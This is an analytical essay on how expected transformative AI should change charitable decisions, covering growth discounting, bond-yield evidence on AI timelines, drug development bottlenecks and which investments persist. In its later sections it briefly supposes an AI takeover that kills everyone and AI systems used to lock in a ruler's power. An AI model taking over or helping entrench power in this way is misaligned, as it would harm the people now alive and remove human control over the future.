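A donor who converts health into money gets the same result only if the conversion rate rises with income. With η = 1, if people become four times as rich and will pay four times as much for a healthy year, each dollar is worth a quarter as much, so the two changes cancel. Fixing the price of a healthy year at today's level and then discounting it for that growth would wrongly remove three quarters of the benefit. Richer people might also buy the treatment themselves, which would change how much the programme adds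 but not the value of being healthy.

### Harms that grow with the economy

Something similar happens with harms that take a percentage of output. Losing 1% of a $100 economy costs $1. After ten years of growth at 15%, the economy is worth $405 and the loss is $4.05, but each dollar is worth only 25 cents with η = 1, so the harm still counts as $1. In general, a harm that grows in proportion to output has an effective discount rate of

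δ + ηg − g = δ + (η − 1)g.

With η = 1, growth doesn't change how much the harm counts. With η = 2, a decade of 15% annual growth still cuts the harm's weight to a quarter. With η below 1, faster growth makes the harm count for more.

Much of the research on climate damage measures harm this way, as a share of output. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak et al., 2026) makes the results of several studies of temperature and output comparable. Where warming had some lasting effect on growth, the studies implied that it would reduce US output by 0.4% to 3.4% by the end of the century. If AI made the US economy ten times larger and the percentage stayed the same, the loss in dollars would also be ten times larger.

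But the percentage may not stay constant as countries grow richer. Kopits and colleagues describe two influential studies that disagree about whether wealth protects a country. Dell and co-authors found in 2012 that a hot year clearly reduces growth in poor countries, with smaller and less certain effects in rich ones. Burke and co-authors found in 2015 no statistically significant difference between the responses of rich and poor countries. If Dell's result is right, rapid growth would shrink the percentage. Measures of output also leave out most of the harm to health. Adding deaths from heat, cold and wildfire smoke raised the estimated damage per tonne of carbon dioxide from $10–$65 to $46–$99. The growth discount should not reduce the weight given to those deaths as it does for lost income.

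### Interest rates as a test of what investors expect

The Ramsey rule also implies that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise with expected growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. With δ = 1% and η = 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. Chow and colleagues used this relationship to forecast transformative AI from interest rates in the bond market.

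Fear of extinction should also raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save for years they may not live to see. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that "doom" and "bliss" are indistinguishable in a standard model of bond prices, because a bond is worth nothing to its owner if everyone is dead or already has all they could want. A donor could therefore infer from high rates that investors expect a large change, but not whether they expect a good one.

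The size of the effect on a bond's yield depends on the bond's maturity. Suppose money becomes useless after the transition, and investors see an even chance of that within 30 years. A payment due in 30 years is then worth half as much to them, which adds about 2.3 percentage points to its annual yield (ln 2 ÷ 30). An even chance within ten years would add 6.9 points to the yield on a ten-year bond. Long bonds are therefore a poor guide to whether the transition will come in 2030 or 2050, and ten-year yields are a better first test for short timelines.

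In 2025 the American government's inflation-protected bonds yielded around 2% for ten years and 2.5% for 30. Ordinary growth of 1% to 1.5% explains those yields without AI. Even the survey panel's slow forecast, a 2.1% annual hazard of transformative AI, would nearly double the 30-year yield if money became useless once it arrived. The yields suggest that either transformative AI is unlikely for decades or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish drew the same conclusion from low 30- to 50-year rates when they first set out the argument in an online post.

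Using inflation-protected bonds and surveys of forecasters in 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates are higher where and when people expect faster growth. But their data cover differences of only a few percentage points, and the relationship could be different if growth jumped to 30%.

### Saving for a share of AI's wealth

Chow and colleagues assume that people who expect to be rich save less. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which they save far more, yet interest rates still rise. AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and each household receives a share of the AI labour based on how much capital it owns that day. Every household therefore tries to own more capital than the others, but none gets ahead because they all do the same.

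When AI labour goes to households in proportion to their wealth, only capital counts towards a household's share, and a household that lends money out owns less capital. Lenders therefore demand extra interest to make up for the AI labour they might miss. This competition for AI labour raises the one-year interest rate to 9.85% with one researcher's AI timelines and to 16.34% with the shorter timelines Maresca took from Metaculus. Without the competition, the rate stays at about 3% in both cases. The 30-year rate is about 12% with the competition, compared with 7.2% and 5.7% without it.

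The same households save about 80% of the economy's output, which Maresca admits is extreme. Real people would save less, because they have rent to pay and many have never thought about AI timelines. The model's exact interest rates deserve little weight, but the mechanism shows that heavy saving need not bring them down.

Maresca has since built a model with the opposite result. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. Investors who own risky assets collect most of the gains. The people who set the price of safe bonds may gain nothing from AI, or lose their wages to it, and they keep saving as a precaution. As in the example of the two villages, a bond's yield depends on income growth among the people who buy it. If this model is closer to the truth,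 low yields are compatible with very short AI timelines.

### How bond yields moved when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell after the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. This is the opposite of what we would expect if good news about AI progress raised interest rates.

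To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, and after correcting for the number of bonds tested, random dates gave a result this extreme about 4% of the time. With 30 days either side, the figure was 13%, which is too high to rule out luck. The pattern became clearer when they split the releases by how Metaculus forecasts of general AI's arrival moved around the same time. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases when the forecast moved earlier, and did not change significantly around the other 13.

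Taken at face value in a standard model, the results imply that each release led investors either to expect 0.049 percentage points less growth a year or to cut the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, those cuts would total 2.9 points, so investors would have needed to put the yearly chance at about 3% or more when ChatGPT appeared, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi also find the numbers surprisingly large and discuss other explanations.

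One explanation, from Maresca, is that the gains go to people who do not set bond prices. Another is that AI enriches wealthy households, which save much of what they gain and push rates down. Hanno Lustig, with Kung and Paron, suggested in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would repair the government's finances and make its debt safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American default. Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fall when a company keeps its new model's inner workings private and rise when anyone can download them. That would fit the idea that yields depend on who collects the gains, though it rests on even fewer releases of each kind.

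### Why low yields prove little

Investors seem to react to AI news, but the direction of their reaction does not show when they expect transformative AI. Chow and colleagues themselves also list reasons why interest rates could stay low. Great uncertainty about growth makes people save as a precaution. If people care mainly about how they compare with their neighbours, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. New products could also keep money valuable, since a person with ten times today's income might spend it all on treatments that do not exist yet. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objected that economic growth "is not really one thing".

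The last two possibilities affect donors as well as bondholders. If new products keep an extra dollar valuable to rich people, the pupil's extra wages also keep their value, and the donor should use a lower η. A donor who explains away low interest rates by pointing to new products therefore cannot consistently dismiss the school's benefits on the grounds that everyone will be rich.

Markets may also be wrong. The forecasters whom Todd scored mostly underestimated AI, and bond traders may have made the same mistake. A trader who spots the error can bet on rising rates, but the bet pays only when other investors change their minds, which could take years. Someone who expects to be dead or very rich by then has little use for the winnings. Borrowing now and spending the money would be a better way to act on the belief, but few people can borrow for 30 years at a rate close to the government's.

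Low bond yields should shift a donor's estimate only slightly towards longer AI timelines. Experts forecast those timelines directly, while yields also depend on saving habits, government debt and who owns which assets.

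## Whether AI would solve other problems without today's work

The hopeful form of the argument is that AI will solve the problems donors work on, making today's programmes unnecessary. Whether that is right depends partly on when the solutions reach people. If an AI designs a perfect malaria vaccine in 2031 but most African children don't get it until 2040, bednets will still save lives during those nine years.

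### The forecast of a compressed century

The best-known hopeful forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. The five to ten years would start once an AI is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. These AIs would design experiments and direct people and robots to carry them out. Amodei expects ways to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, an end to most cancer, and perhaps a lifespan of 150 years.

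The forecast depends on Amodei's view that about one big discovery a year, such as gene editing or mRNA vaccines, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that the same few people make many of these discoveries. Some could have come much sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If biology is short of clever researchers, millions of artificial ones could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. Amodei doubts that they could go a hundred times as fast, because cells and animals take time to grow and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

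CRISPR is a favourable example, though, because most obscure findings in biology never prove useful. Nobody knows how many an AI would have to test before it found one as useful as CRISPR.

By late 2026, AI's record in science was uneven. It had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check answers without waiting for results from patients. In biology, its best-known success was still AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2021 DeepMind released predictions for every protein in the human body. Researchers had needed about 50 years to work out half as many, according to Transformer's August 2026 article *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*. But AlphaFold's developers had a large, clean collection of measured protein shapes to train it on and a clear way to check the results. Nobody has such a collection for cancer, which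 is more than 200 diseases, and biologists can't easily make one because measuring what is inside a cell kills it.

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Amodei conceded in August that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises". This is only weak evidence against his forecast, because a drug that an AI designed in 2024 would normally still be in trials, and the period the forecast covers may only just have begun.

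### From a molecule to a patient

On the podcast *Hard Drugs*, Dattani and Jacob Trefethen went through the steps of making a new medicine to see which ones AI could shorten. Trefethen, who works at Coefficient Giving, said that friends in San Francisco expect AI agents to work out human biology within years, while drug developers mostly think that discovery is not the main obstacle. The developers point to side effects, the cost of trials, the difficulty of making new kinds of medicine, and health systems that fail to get drugs to patients.

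In drug development, AI has so far saved the most time at the discovery stage. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick a protein to target and to design a compound that blocks it. The result, rentosertib, is a pill for a disease that scars the lungs, and it is one of the most advanced drugs developed this way. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the protein to a compound ready for formal safety testing took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, puts the usual time at three to five years.

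AI may also find new uses for old drugs. The Chinese scientist Tu Youyou discovered the malaria drug artemisinin by searching more than 2,000 traditional recipes and testing the promising ones, without knowing how any of them worked. Trefethen sees no reason a language model could not help with that kind of search, and is especially hopeful about simple pills, because companies already know how to make them cheaply. But the model would need case reports and doctors' notes, and privacy rules may block access to them.

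Next, researchers have to test the drug in people. Rentosertib did well in a small trial of 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in those on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on a placebo. The final, larger trial began in September 2026. About 320 patients will each take the pill or a placebo for a year, and AIAIAI.FYI gives October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. This trial alone will take about three years, which is roughly the most time AI can have saved in discovery. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that AI-discovered drugs pass the first phase of trials more often than others do, but that this advantage may not last. Some have done worse than rentosertib, including one for the nerve disease ALS that failed to get beyond an early trial.

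Amodei expects AI to shorten the whole process of developing a drug to about a year. He argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the highly effective mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. The genomics researcher Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei is confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. If AI raised the success rate from about 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, but doctors would still have to recruit patients and wait for side effects to appear.

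Amodei is right about drugs that work extremely well, because they need much smaller trials. If 2% of untreated patients break a bone each year, researchers would need about 14,500 patients to show within a year that a drug prevents 30% of those fractures (with an 80% chance of a statistically significant result). If the drug prevented every fracture, fewer than 1,000 would be enough. But in Alzheimer's disease or ageing, the harm can take decades to appear, so even a perfect preventive drug would need a long trial unless regulators accepted an early sign, such as a change in the blood. Getting such signs accepted can also be slow. In osteoporosis, a disease of brittle bones, the effort to qualify bone density as such a sign took 12 years, which Teslo blames on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process rather than any gap in the science.

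Long trials also put investors off. Osteoporosis researchers have an unusually good animal test, and about 84% of their final-phase trials succeed, compared with an average of 58%. Yet only two new drugs are in late-stage development, because each final trial follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Trial costs may not be the whole explanation, since cheap older treatments probably discourage investors too. But cancer research also suggests that long trials deter investment. Regulators usually accept early signs of benefit for blood cancers, but only about half the time for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money.

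Approval itself can be fairly quick. In September 2026, the FDA agreed to give a fast review to zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug whose description as AI-designed is disputed, and it should decide by the end of March 2027. Much of the delay comes before a trial starts, and although AI can help companies draft the paperwork, it can't change the rules. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee agrees and the company has notified the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo that this gets drugs to the first patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

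A company then has to make the drug, and someone has to get it to patients. Pills are easier to make than antibodies or gene therapies, which worry Trefethen more because they are harder to supply to everyone. Kudymowa's *What does AI progress mean for health systems* compares the problems of health services in poorer countries with what AI is likely to do in the next two to five years. She found that AI helps most where the problem is missing information or poor coordination, as in tracking outbreaks, following up patients and managing supplies. It helps much less where a country lacks nurses, clinics or money.

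AI can also move a bottleneck without removing it. Suppose a clinic diagnoses 80 tuberculosis patients a month and can treat 100. If AI that reads chest X-rays raises diagnoses to 200, the clinic treats only 20 more people a month and the other 100 have to wait. Kudymowa therefore advises funders to check that the next stage of care can handle the extra patients before they pay for an AI tool. Her forecast covers only the next few years, so it does not rule out that much more capable AI, with robots, would later make up for missing staff.

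Some of the slow steps need work long before the cures exist. Mousa, in a call for grant proposals for Coefficient Giving, noted that trial sites and regulatory capacity in poorer countries take a long time to build. If AI did speed up discovery, a country that had put off building them would wait longer for the cures.

### Which problems AI could solve alone

Clatterbuck and colleagues at Rethink Priorities proposed a test for telling which problems AI is likely to solve without much human help. A funder lists the kinds of change a project needs, such as a new invention, a lower price, a new law or a change in people's habits. The more separate changes it needs, the less likely AI is to bring about all of them. If a project needs four independent changes and each has an 80% chance, the project has a 41% chance of success. If AI made the invention certain, that would rise only to 51%. In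 practice the changes are linked. For example, a very cheap invention can reduce political opposition, so AI may help more than this calculation suggests.

The funder then considers whether AI would help bring about each change, and whether it would also help opponents. Clatterbuck is most confident that AI will help with invention, fairly confident that it will help with costs, and much less sure that it will improve politics or culture.

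Malaria is one of the best cases for waiting for AI, because it needs better drugs and vaccines, and no industry profits from the disease or will use AI to defend it. An invention could also make delivery easier. Health workers now have to treat people every time they fall ill, whereas a one-dose vaccine would take a single visit. Releasing mosquitoes that cannot carry the parasite would not require reaching patients at all, though governments would have to allow it. A bednet bought today is still useful, however, because it will wear out in about three years, probably before any such solution arrives.

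Drugs that can keep people with HIV alive for decades already exist, but in 2025 the United States cut much of the money and staff that got them to patients in poorer countries. Clatterbuck cites an estimate of 14 million lives lost to the aid cuts by 2030, counting deaths from all causes, not just HIV. More intelligence would not have replaced the missing money. AI might find a one-time cure, which would need fewer clinics than daily pills, but someone would still have to pay for it. The cuts also disrupted the health surveys and record systems that AI tools rely on for data.

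Ending factory farming is harder still, because it would take cheap meat from cells or plants, factories to make it, laws that allow its sale and people willing to eat it. Meat companies can use AI too, to lower their costs and promote their products. An aligned AI may even help farmers raise more animals, because most people want to eat meat.

Clatterbuck had also argued that building the factories would take years. A reader replied that AI could go straight to an efficient process instead of gradually improving a poor one, and that investors made rich by AI could pay for many factories at once, so the build-out might take only a couple of years. Clatterbuck agreed that this part of the case had been weak and relied instead on law and custom. Many well-off shoppers already buy meat from better-treated animals. Clatterbuck thought more people would probably do so if they were richer, but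 was less confident that they would switch to meat grown from cells. Habits might change quickly if the new meat were far cheaper, however, and Clatterbuck was unsure what would happen in that case. Campaigns for laws that allow the new meat would then matter more than laboratory work, much as Conrad advised.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress*, gave a broader reason to expect faster delivery. They think the main barrier to medical progress is that the world economy is too small to provide the infrastructure that radical new treatments need. If they are right, AI that makes the economy much larger would speed up manufacture and delivery as well as discovery. But even an economy growing 15% a year takes five years to double.

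### How quickly businesses have taken up AI

Most American businesses did not use AI four years after ChatGPT appeared, even though the country is rich and has good internet access. A quarter used it, as did more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Many companies that used AI had gained little from it. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share had stopped rising.

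These figures are evidence of how long organisations take to change the way they work, as clinics and supply chains would have to. They are weaker evidence of how long a new drug would take to reach patients, since a patient can benefit from it without ever using AI. Amodei points out that medicines, once approved, generally do get used. The Census figure also gives a corner shop the same weight as a hospital chain, so it probably understates how much of the economy AI has reached. Most of the AI tools that firms use today require staff to learn them, but an AI that could run a whole business might spread by outcompeting the firms that were slow to adopt it.

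### Benefits that arrive before the solution

Even if AI does solve a problem, it cancels only the benefits that would have come after people have the solution. The earlier formula, with k = 0, treated every benefit as lost from the day that transformative AI arrives. If a solution takes a further L years to reach people, a benefit due in year t is lost only if AI arrived before year t − L. The survival probability S(t) then becomes S(t − L), and it equals 1 for the first L years. With a constant hazard, a permanent benefit of one unit a year is worth

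V = (1 − e^(−ρL))/ρ + e^(−ρL)/(ρ + h).

The table gives the share of value lost with h = 10%, ρ = 4% and k = 0.

| Years from AI to delivered solution | Loss on a three-year benefit | Loss on a permanent benefit | Loss on the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 71% | 96% |
| 5 | none | 58% | 94% |
| 10 | none | 48% | 90% |
| 20 | none | 32% | 74% |

A five-year delay is enough to preserve the bednet's full value, but it helps the school little because the school's benefits start much later. Even with a 20-year delay, the school loses more than two thirds of its value, and the medicine does more good than the school.

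The table also assumes that AI is certain to solve the problem eventually. If the chance is only 60%, and the benefit continues in full if AI doesn't solve the problem, each loss shrinks to 60% of the figure shown. With a ten-year delay, the school then loses 54% of its value instead of 90%, and the donor should still fund it. A donor can estimate the chance with Clatterbuck's test, and the delay from the steps between discovery and delivery.

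Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He expects even this to need "a huge effort in global health, philanthropy, political advocacy", so funders who give up on such work because AI is coming would delay the benefits further.

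## Which investments keep their value after the change

The school is a better investment than the medicine at any arrival date if its persistence share k is above one third. To estimate k, the donor has to work out what could make an investment stop mattering and how likely the transition is to cause that.

### How a lasting difference ends

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models this for people who hope to influence the very distant future. Suppose a donor helps create an independent court in a country that had none. Tarsney calls anything that later cancels the difference an exogenous nullifying event. The event can be negative, such as a coup that destroys the court, or positive, such as a later government's decision to create a court that would have happened even without the donor. After either event, the country is in the same position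 as if the donor had kept the money.

A constant rate of r such events a year reduces later benefits just as a constant hazard from AI does, so in the simpler of Tarsney's two models the investment is worth

V = p · v · ∫ e^(−rt) dt,

where p is how much it raises the chance of reaching the better state and v is how much better that state is per year. Over a very long future the integral comes to about 1/r, so halving the rate doubles the value. At r = 10%, 99% of the effect has arrived within 46 years.

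The answer depends heavily on the inputs. On Tarsney's most cautious assumptions, $1 million spent on reducing the risk of extinction beats the same sum spent on public health only if nullifying events happen less often than about once every 80 million years. With more generous guesses about what the money achieves and how many people there will be, it beats public health even if they happen about once every 170 years.

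Tarsney's model starts a thousand years from now and keeps the rate constant. For a donor in 2026, the transition is more like a short period in which nullifying events of both kinds are unusually likely. Let a be the chance that the court exists after the transition if the donor pays for it, and c the chance that it exists if the donor doesn't. Let w be the good the court does each year after the transition, relative to before. In a transition that people survive, the share of the benefit that continues is

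(a − c) × w.

With a = 70%, c = 20% and w = 1, the court keeps half its value. Multiplying that half by the chance that people survive the transition gives k.

Donors tend to worry that a gain will be undone and forget that it might have come later without them. American state referendums show how often the second can happen. A policy that wins 51% of the vote is much like one that wins 49%, so comparing the two shows what passing it changed. Among policies that faced close votes since 1900, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force a century later, but so were just under 40% of the narrow losers, because many of those passed at a later attempt. Of the original 100-point difference between winners and losers, repeal removed about 20 points and later adoption removed about 40.

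### The case for counting nothing

Vaintrob and West advise counting no impact after the transition without a specific reason, because charities get results by using particular features of the present economy, such as a company's fear of bad publicity. If AI replaces the company or the government that regulates it, nobody can say what the same pressure will achieve, and it may do harm as easily as good. Vaintrob and West also reject the argument that the stakes after the transition are so high that a tiny chance of influencing the outcome is enough.

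In their example of the McDonald's cage-free promise, an economy without human labour would change all three numbers. The chance a falls if the company may disappear or drop the promise, c rises if richer customers would pay for better eggs anyway, and w falls if something else replaces the laying hen, as tractors replaced oxen. With a = 40%, c = 20% and w = 0.5, which seem fairly generous guesses, the promise keeps a tenth of its value.

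How much other work the rule excludes depends on how often a specific reason exists. Vaintrob and West gave one when they said that parts of American law are unusually likely to survive. The law directs the agriculture department to buy surplus farm products, so it could keep animal farms in business after people have stopped eating meat. Many dockworkers still collect pay under old contracts although machines now do their work. In both cases the law or contract outlasts the economy that produced it, but a donor would not have paid for either outcome.

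### What could carry value through

A reader asked Ajeya Cotra, who had written a forecast of AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, whether work done before transformative AI could predictably matter afterwards, other than by changing how the transition goes. Cotra's first intuition was that the best reason to expect an effect to last more than several hundred years is lock-in, meaning technology that passes on values far more reliably than people do now. One example was a space probe carrying instructions for creating digital life, with error correction to prevent drift. Cotra suspected that many people ignore effects after the transition because they expect such technology to follow soon after transformative AI, leaving little time to influence anything.

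The reader replied that people had turned Cotra's "most compelling reason" into the only reason. Countries, religions and political systems survived the Industrial Revolution, and campaigns for democracy and against slavery began before it. The reply is convincing for most donors, because Cotra was discussing effects that last for centuries. A court that works for 40 years after the transition justifies the donation even without lock-in.

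MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) makes the fullest case for persistence. Laws and regimes have always changed because rulers die, their successors want different things, and rivals or new inventions upset their plans. MacAskill thinks AI could remove all of these causes. A dominant government could train an AI to understand a constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it. The government could then put the AI in charge of the police and army, store copies in several places, and periodically reload the original to check whether later versions have drifted. Two countries could similarly bind themselves to a treaty if each could inspect the other's military AI and confirm that it would obey the treaty.

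Power could also become permanent in stages. A government that is secure for ten years can use them to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. Because the periods double, ten successes in a row cover 10,230 years. The chance of that is 35% if each attempt has a 90% chance of success, and about one in a thousand if each has a 50% chance. So the conclusion depends heavily on how secure the first few governments are, and nobody has good evidence about that.

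Lock-in makes k more extreme without clearly raising it on average. A court would be very durable if the people who control the transition adopt its law, and would probably disappear if they prefer their own. The benefit of permanence also depends on the discount rate. A law with a half-life of 50 years ordinarily has a 1.4% chance of ending each year. If the transition makes it permanent, its value from then on rises by about a third at an ordinary discount rate of 4%, and fifteenfold at the Stern Review's 0.1%. Most donors can therefore ignore the possibility of permanence, but it dominates the calculation for anyone who gives the distant future nearly full weight.

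Physical assets don't depend on political luck to keep their value, but they do depend on people continuing to use them. *Roman Roads to Prosperity* (Dalgaard, Kaarsen and colleagues, 2021) divides the Roman Empire of 117 CE into squares roughly 70 kilometres across and compares places within the same country and language area. In Europe, places with more Roman roads have more modern roads and more economic activity today, even after allowing for geography. The paper finds no significant link in the Middle East and North Africa, where people gave up wheeled vehicles between the fourth and sixth centuries, camel caravans took other routes, and the roads fell into disrepair.

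The Romans built their roads mainly to move troops, but the roads later served carts, market towns and cars. Electricity grids and ports might likewise stay useful through an AI transition, since a robot factory needs power and shipping too. But Dalgaard and colleagues cannot tell whether the roads created economic activity or drew it from places without roads, and a donor who cares about everyone has little reason to fund a shift in prosperity from one place to another.

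Knowledge is easy to preserve, so a is close to 1. But if AI would soon have found the same result, c is also close to 1, and the difference between them is close to 0. The safest knowledge to pay for is a record of something that will later be gone. An AI in 2050 cannot survey the health of Malawian children in 2027, however capable it is. People also keep their health, skills and beliefs through any transition they survive, though AI may later give the same advantages to people whom no donor helped.

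### Six investments compared

The table applies this to six investments, assuming that people survive the transition. The last column gives rough judgements of how much of the yearly benefit would continue.

| Investment | What could carry it through | Most likely failure | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednet | The child it protected is alive | The net wears out in about three years | None for the net, high for the child |
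| Vaccine factory | Buildings, power and staff can switch to new products | New medicines need different equipment, or AI makes factories cheap | Low to middling |
| Court system | Later governments or AI systems inherit its law | A ruler whose police are machines ignores it | Either high or near zero |
| Treaty | Each side can check the other and would lose by cheating | One side gains a decisive lead, or the subject becomes obsolete | Either high or near zero |
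| Trained civil service | Staff know the law, the records and the people | AI takes over the work | Low, but it may do most good during the transition |
| Social movement | Members keep their beliefs and contacts | Strikes and boycotts lose their force, or the issue disappears | Middling, and hard to predict |

A durable investment can still lose its value. The factory may stand for 50 years, but if robots can build a better one in a few months, c is close to 1 and the old building makes little difference. A factory that can produce many different vaccines is a better investment than one built around a single product, and it is worth most if supplies are short in the first years after AI finds new vaccines.

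Courts and treaties depend on powerful people having some reason to obey them. A government that can replace its taxpayers, soldiers and foreign lenders with machines has far fewer reasons to obey than one that needs them. A single average for k, the share of its value an investment keeps, would hide this. If a court is equally likely to keep all its value or none, k is 0.5, but a donor may be able to influence which happens, whereas nobody can influence whether a bednet keeps its value.

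Social movements also stand to lose leverage. Workers whose labour has no value gain nothing by threatening to strike, though they can still vote if elections survive. But a movement's members can take up a new cause in a week, while a factory cannot be converted to a new use that quickly. A movement that teaches people to organise will probably keep more of its value than one that exists to win a single law.

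### Institutions that are ready in time

Building a good court or tax office takes many years, but the work can still be worthwhile if timelines are short, because institutions affect the transition to transformative AI itself. Somebody will have to decide who owns the new wealth, whether emergency powers expire, and what the police may do with AI. If a court settles one of those questions well, people benefit during the transition, even if the court doesn't survive it.

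The period may be decisive for a reason MacAskill illustrates with an immortal Stalin, who could fill the government, the police and the army with copies of himself. Real rulers have always needed help from people who might refuse, but once AI can do officials' jobs, their refusal no longer constrains a ruler. Rules about when a government may replace officials with AI, and whose orders that AI must follow, are therefore worth most if they exist before the replacement starts.

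However, the institution has to be ready in time. With a hazard of 10% a year, an institution that takes five years to build has a 61% chance of being finished before the transition begins, and one that takes 20 years has a 14% chance. At the slower pace that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect, the 20-year project has a 65% chance. Even at the 10% hazard, if AI's effects take another ten years to reach the country, the 20-year project's chance of being ready for them is 37%.

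Suppose that an institution takes T years to build and then does one unit of good a year until the transition, with k = 0 afterwards. If it is ready in time, it also improves the transition by an amount worth G years of its ordinary work. If it isn't, it achieves nothing. The prospect of AI then makes the institution more valuable than it would be in a world without AI only if

G > [(1 + h/ρ) · e^(hT) − 1] / h.

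With h = 10% and ρ = 4%, an institution that already works needs G to be above 25. That threshold rises to 48 if the institution takes five years to start working, and to about 250 if it takes 20 years. At the experts' slower pace, the threshold for the 20-year case is 63.

G could conceivably be 48, because a court that stops a president from using the upheaval to rule for life may benefit the country more than 48 ordinary years of fair trials. But G is an expected value, so if the court has a 10% chance of stopping the president, success has to be worth 480 ordinary years for G to reach 48. AI therefore makes institution-building more valuable than ever only if the stakes are very high or the court is likely to win. Many projects will fall short of that and still be worth funding, because they only have to beat the donor's alternatives.

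On this calculation, repairing existing institutions is a better investment than founding new ones. Training judges in a court that people already obey, or protecting an election commission from political control, can make a difference within a few years. A new university department of public administration whose first graduates reach senior posts in 2050 would probably be too late on most of the forecasts.

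Institutions in the countries that build the most advanced AI have the greatest influence on how the transition goes for everyone. Courts and ministries elsewhere mainly affect what happens when AI reaches their own countries, though they may have longer to prepare. The strength of Malawi's tax office, for example, may determine whether the country can tax and share out any of the new wealth, but a donor who strengthens it shouldn't claim credit for influencing how California regulates AI.

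The historical evidence on how well institutions last is mixed. MacAskill points out that the values the American founders wrote into their constitution have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. If the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders will have shaped the very long term. But people tend to remember the constitutions that lasted rather than those that failed, such as the one France adopted in 1791 and abandoned within a year.

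The referendum figures are a better guide because they cover failures as well as successes, but they probably overstate how well policies will last in the future. Those policies seem to have lasted mainly because people stopped paying attention to them, and the ones likely to attract more interest lasted less well. An AI transition would draw attention back to laws on policing, property and welfare. An obscure rule about land records could easily survive that, but supporters of a famous rule about who controls the army would have to win the argument for it again.

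### Whether anyone can know the sign

A lasting effect could also be harmful. West gave the example of a proposed declaration of the rights of Mother Earth, which would protect all beings from certain changes to their genes. If it became permanent, it could stop people from altering farm animals to feel less pain, even though it sounds good for animals. Building institutions carries the same risk, because a state with better records and better-trained officials can find more dissidents as well as pay benefits to more people.

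If an effect is good with probability q and otherwise equally bad, its expected value is 2q − 1 times its size. That is zero at q = 50%, a fifth of its size at 60%, and three fifths at 80%. A donor doesn't need to be certain, but even moderate doubt removes much of the expected value. The court that kept half its value in the first example would keep only a tenth of its original value if the donor were 60% sure that a stronger court will do good.

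MacAskill replied that people who make this objection usually do claim to know whether some very long-run effects are good or bad. Many of them, for example, work to prevent an AI takeover. An AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation, so calling a takeover bad in the long term means judging that civilisation worse than a human one. MacAskill argued that anyone who can make that comparison has no clear reason to refuse to compare a future led by the United States with one led by China.

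This shows an inconsistency in some people's views, but it doesn't supply the missing knowledge. People can also oppose a takeover because it would kill those now alive, without having an opinion about the next million years. Cotra's reader cited the campaigners against slavery as people with predictably good effects, but they are easy to pick in hindsight, because others who expected to improve the distant future were wrong and are less often remembered.

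The objection weakens as the period gets shorter. Political experts' forecasts get much worse over about five years, but Tarsney notes that in the best-known data they remain better than chance. Over the first decade or two of a transition, a court that can order the release of a wrongly arrested person is very likely to do more good than harm. Over a thousand years q may well be close to 50%, but at a 4% discount rate those years add almost nothing to the total. The objection is serious for people whose case rests on the very distant future, but much less so for a ministry or foundation planning for 2050.

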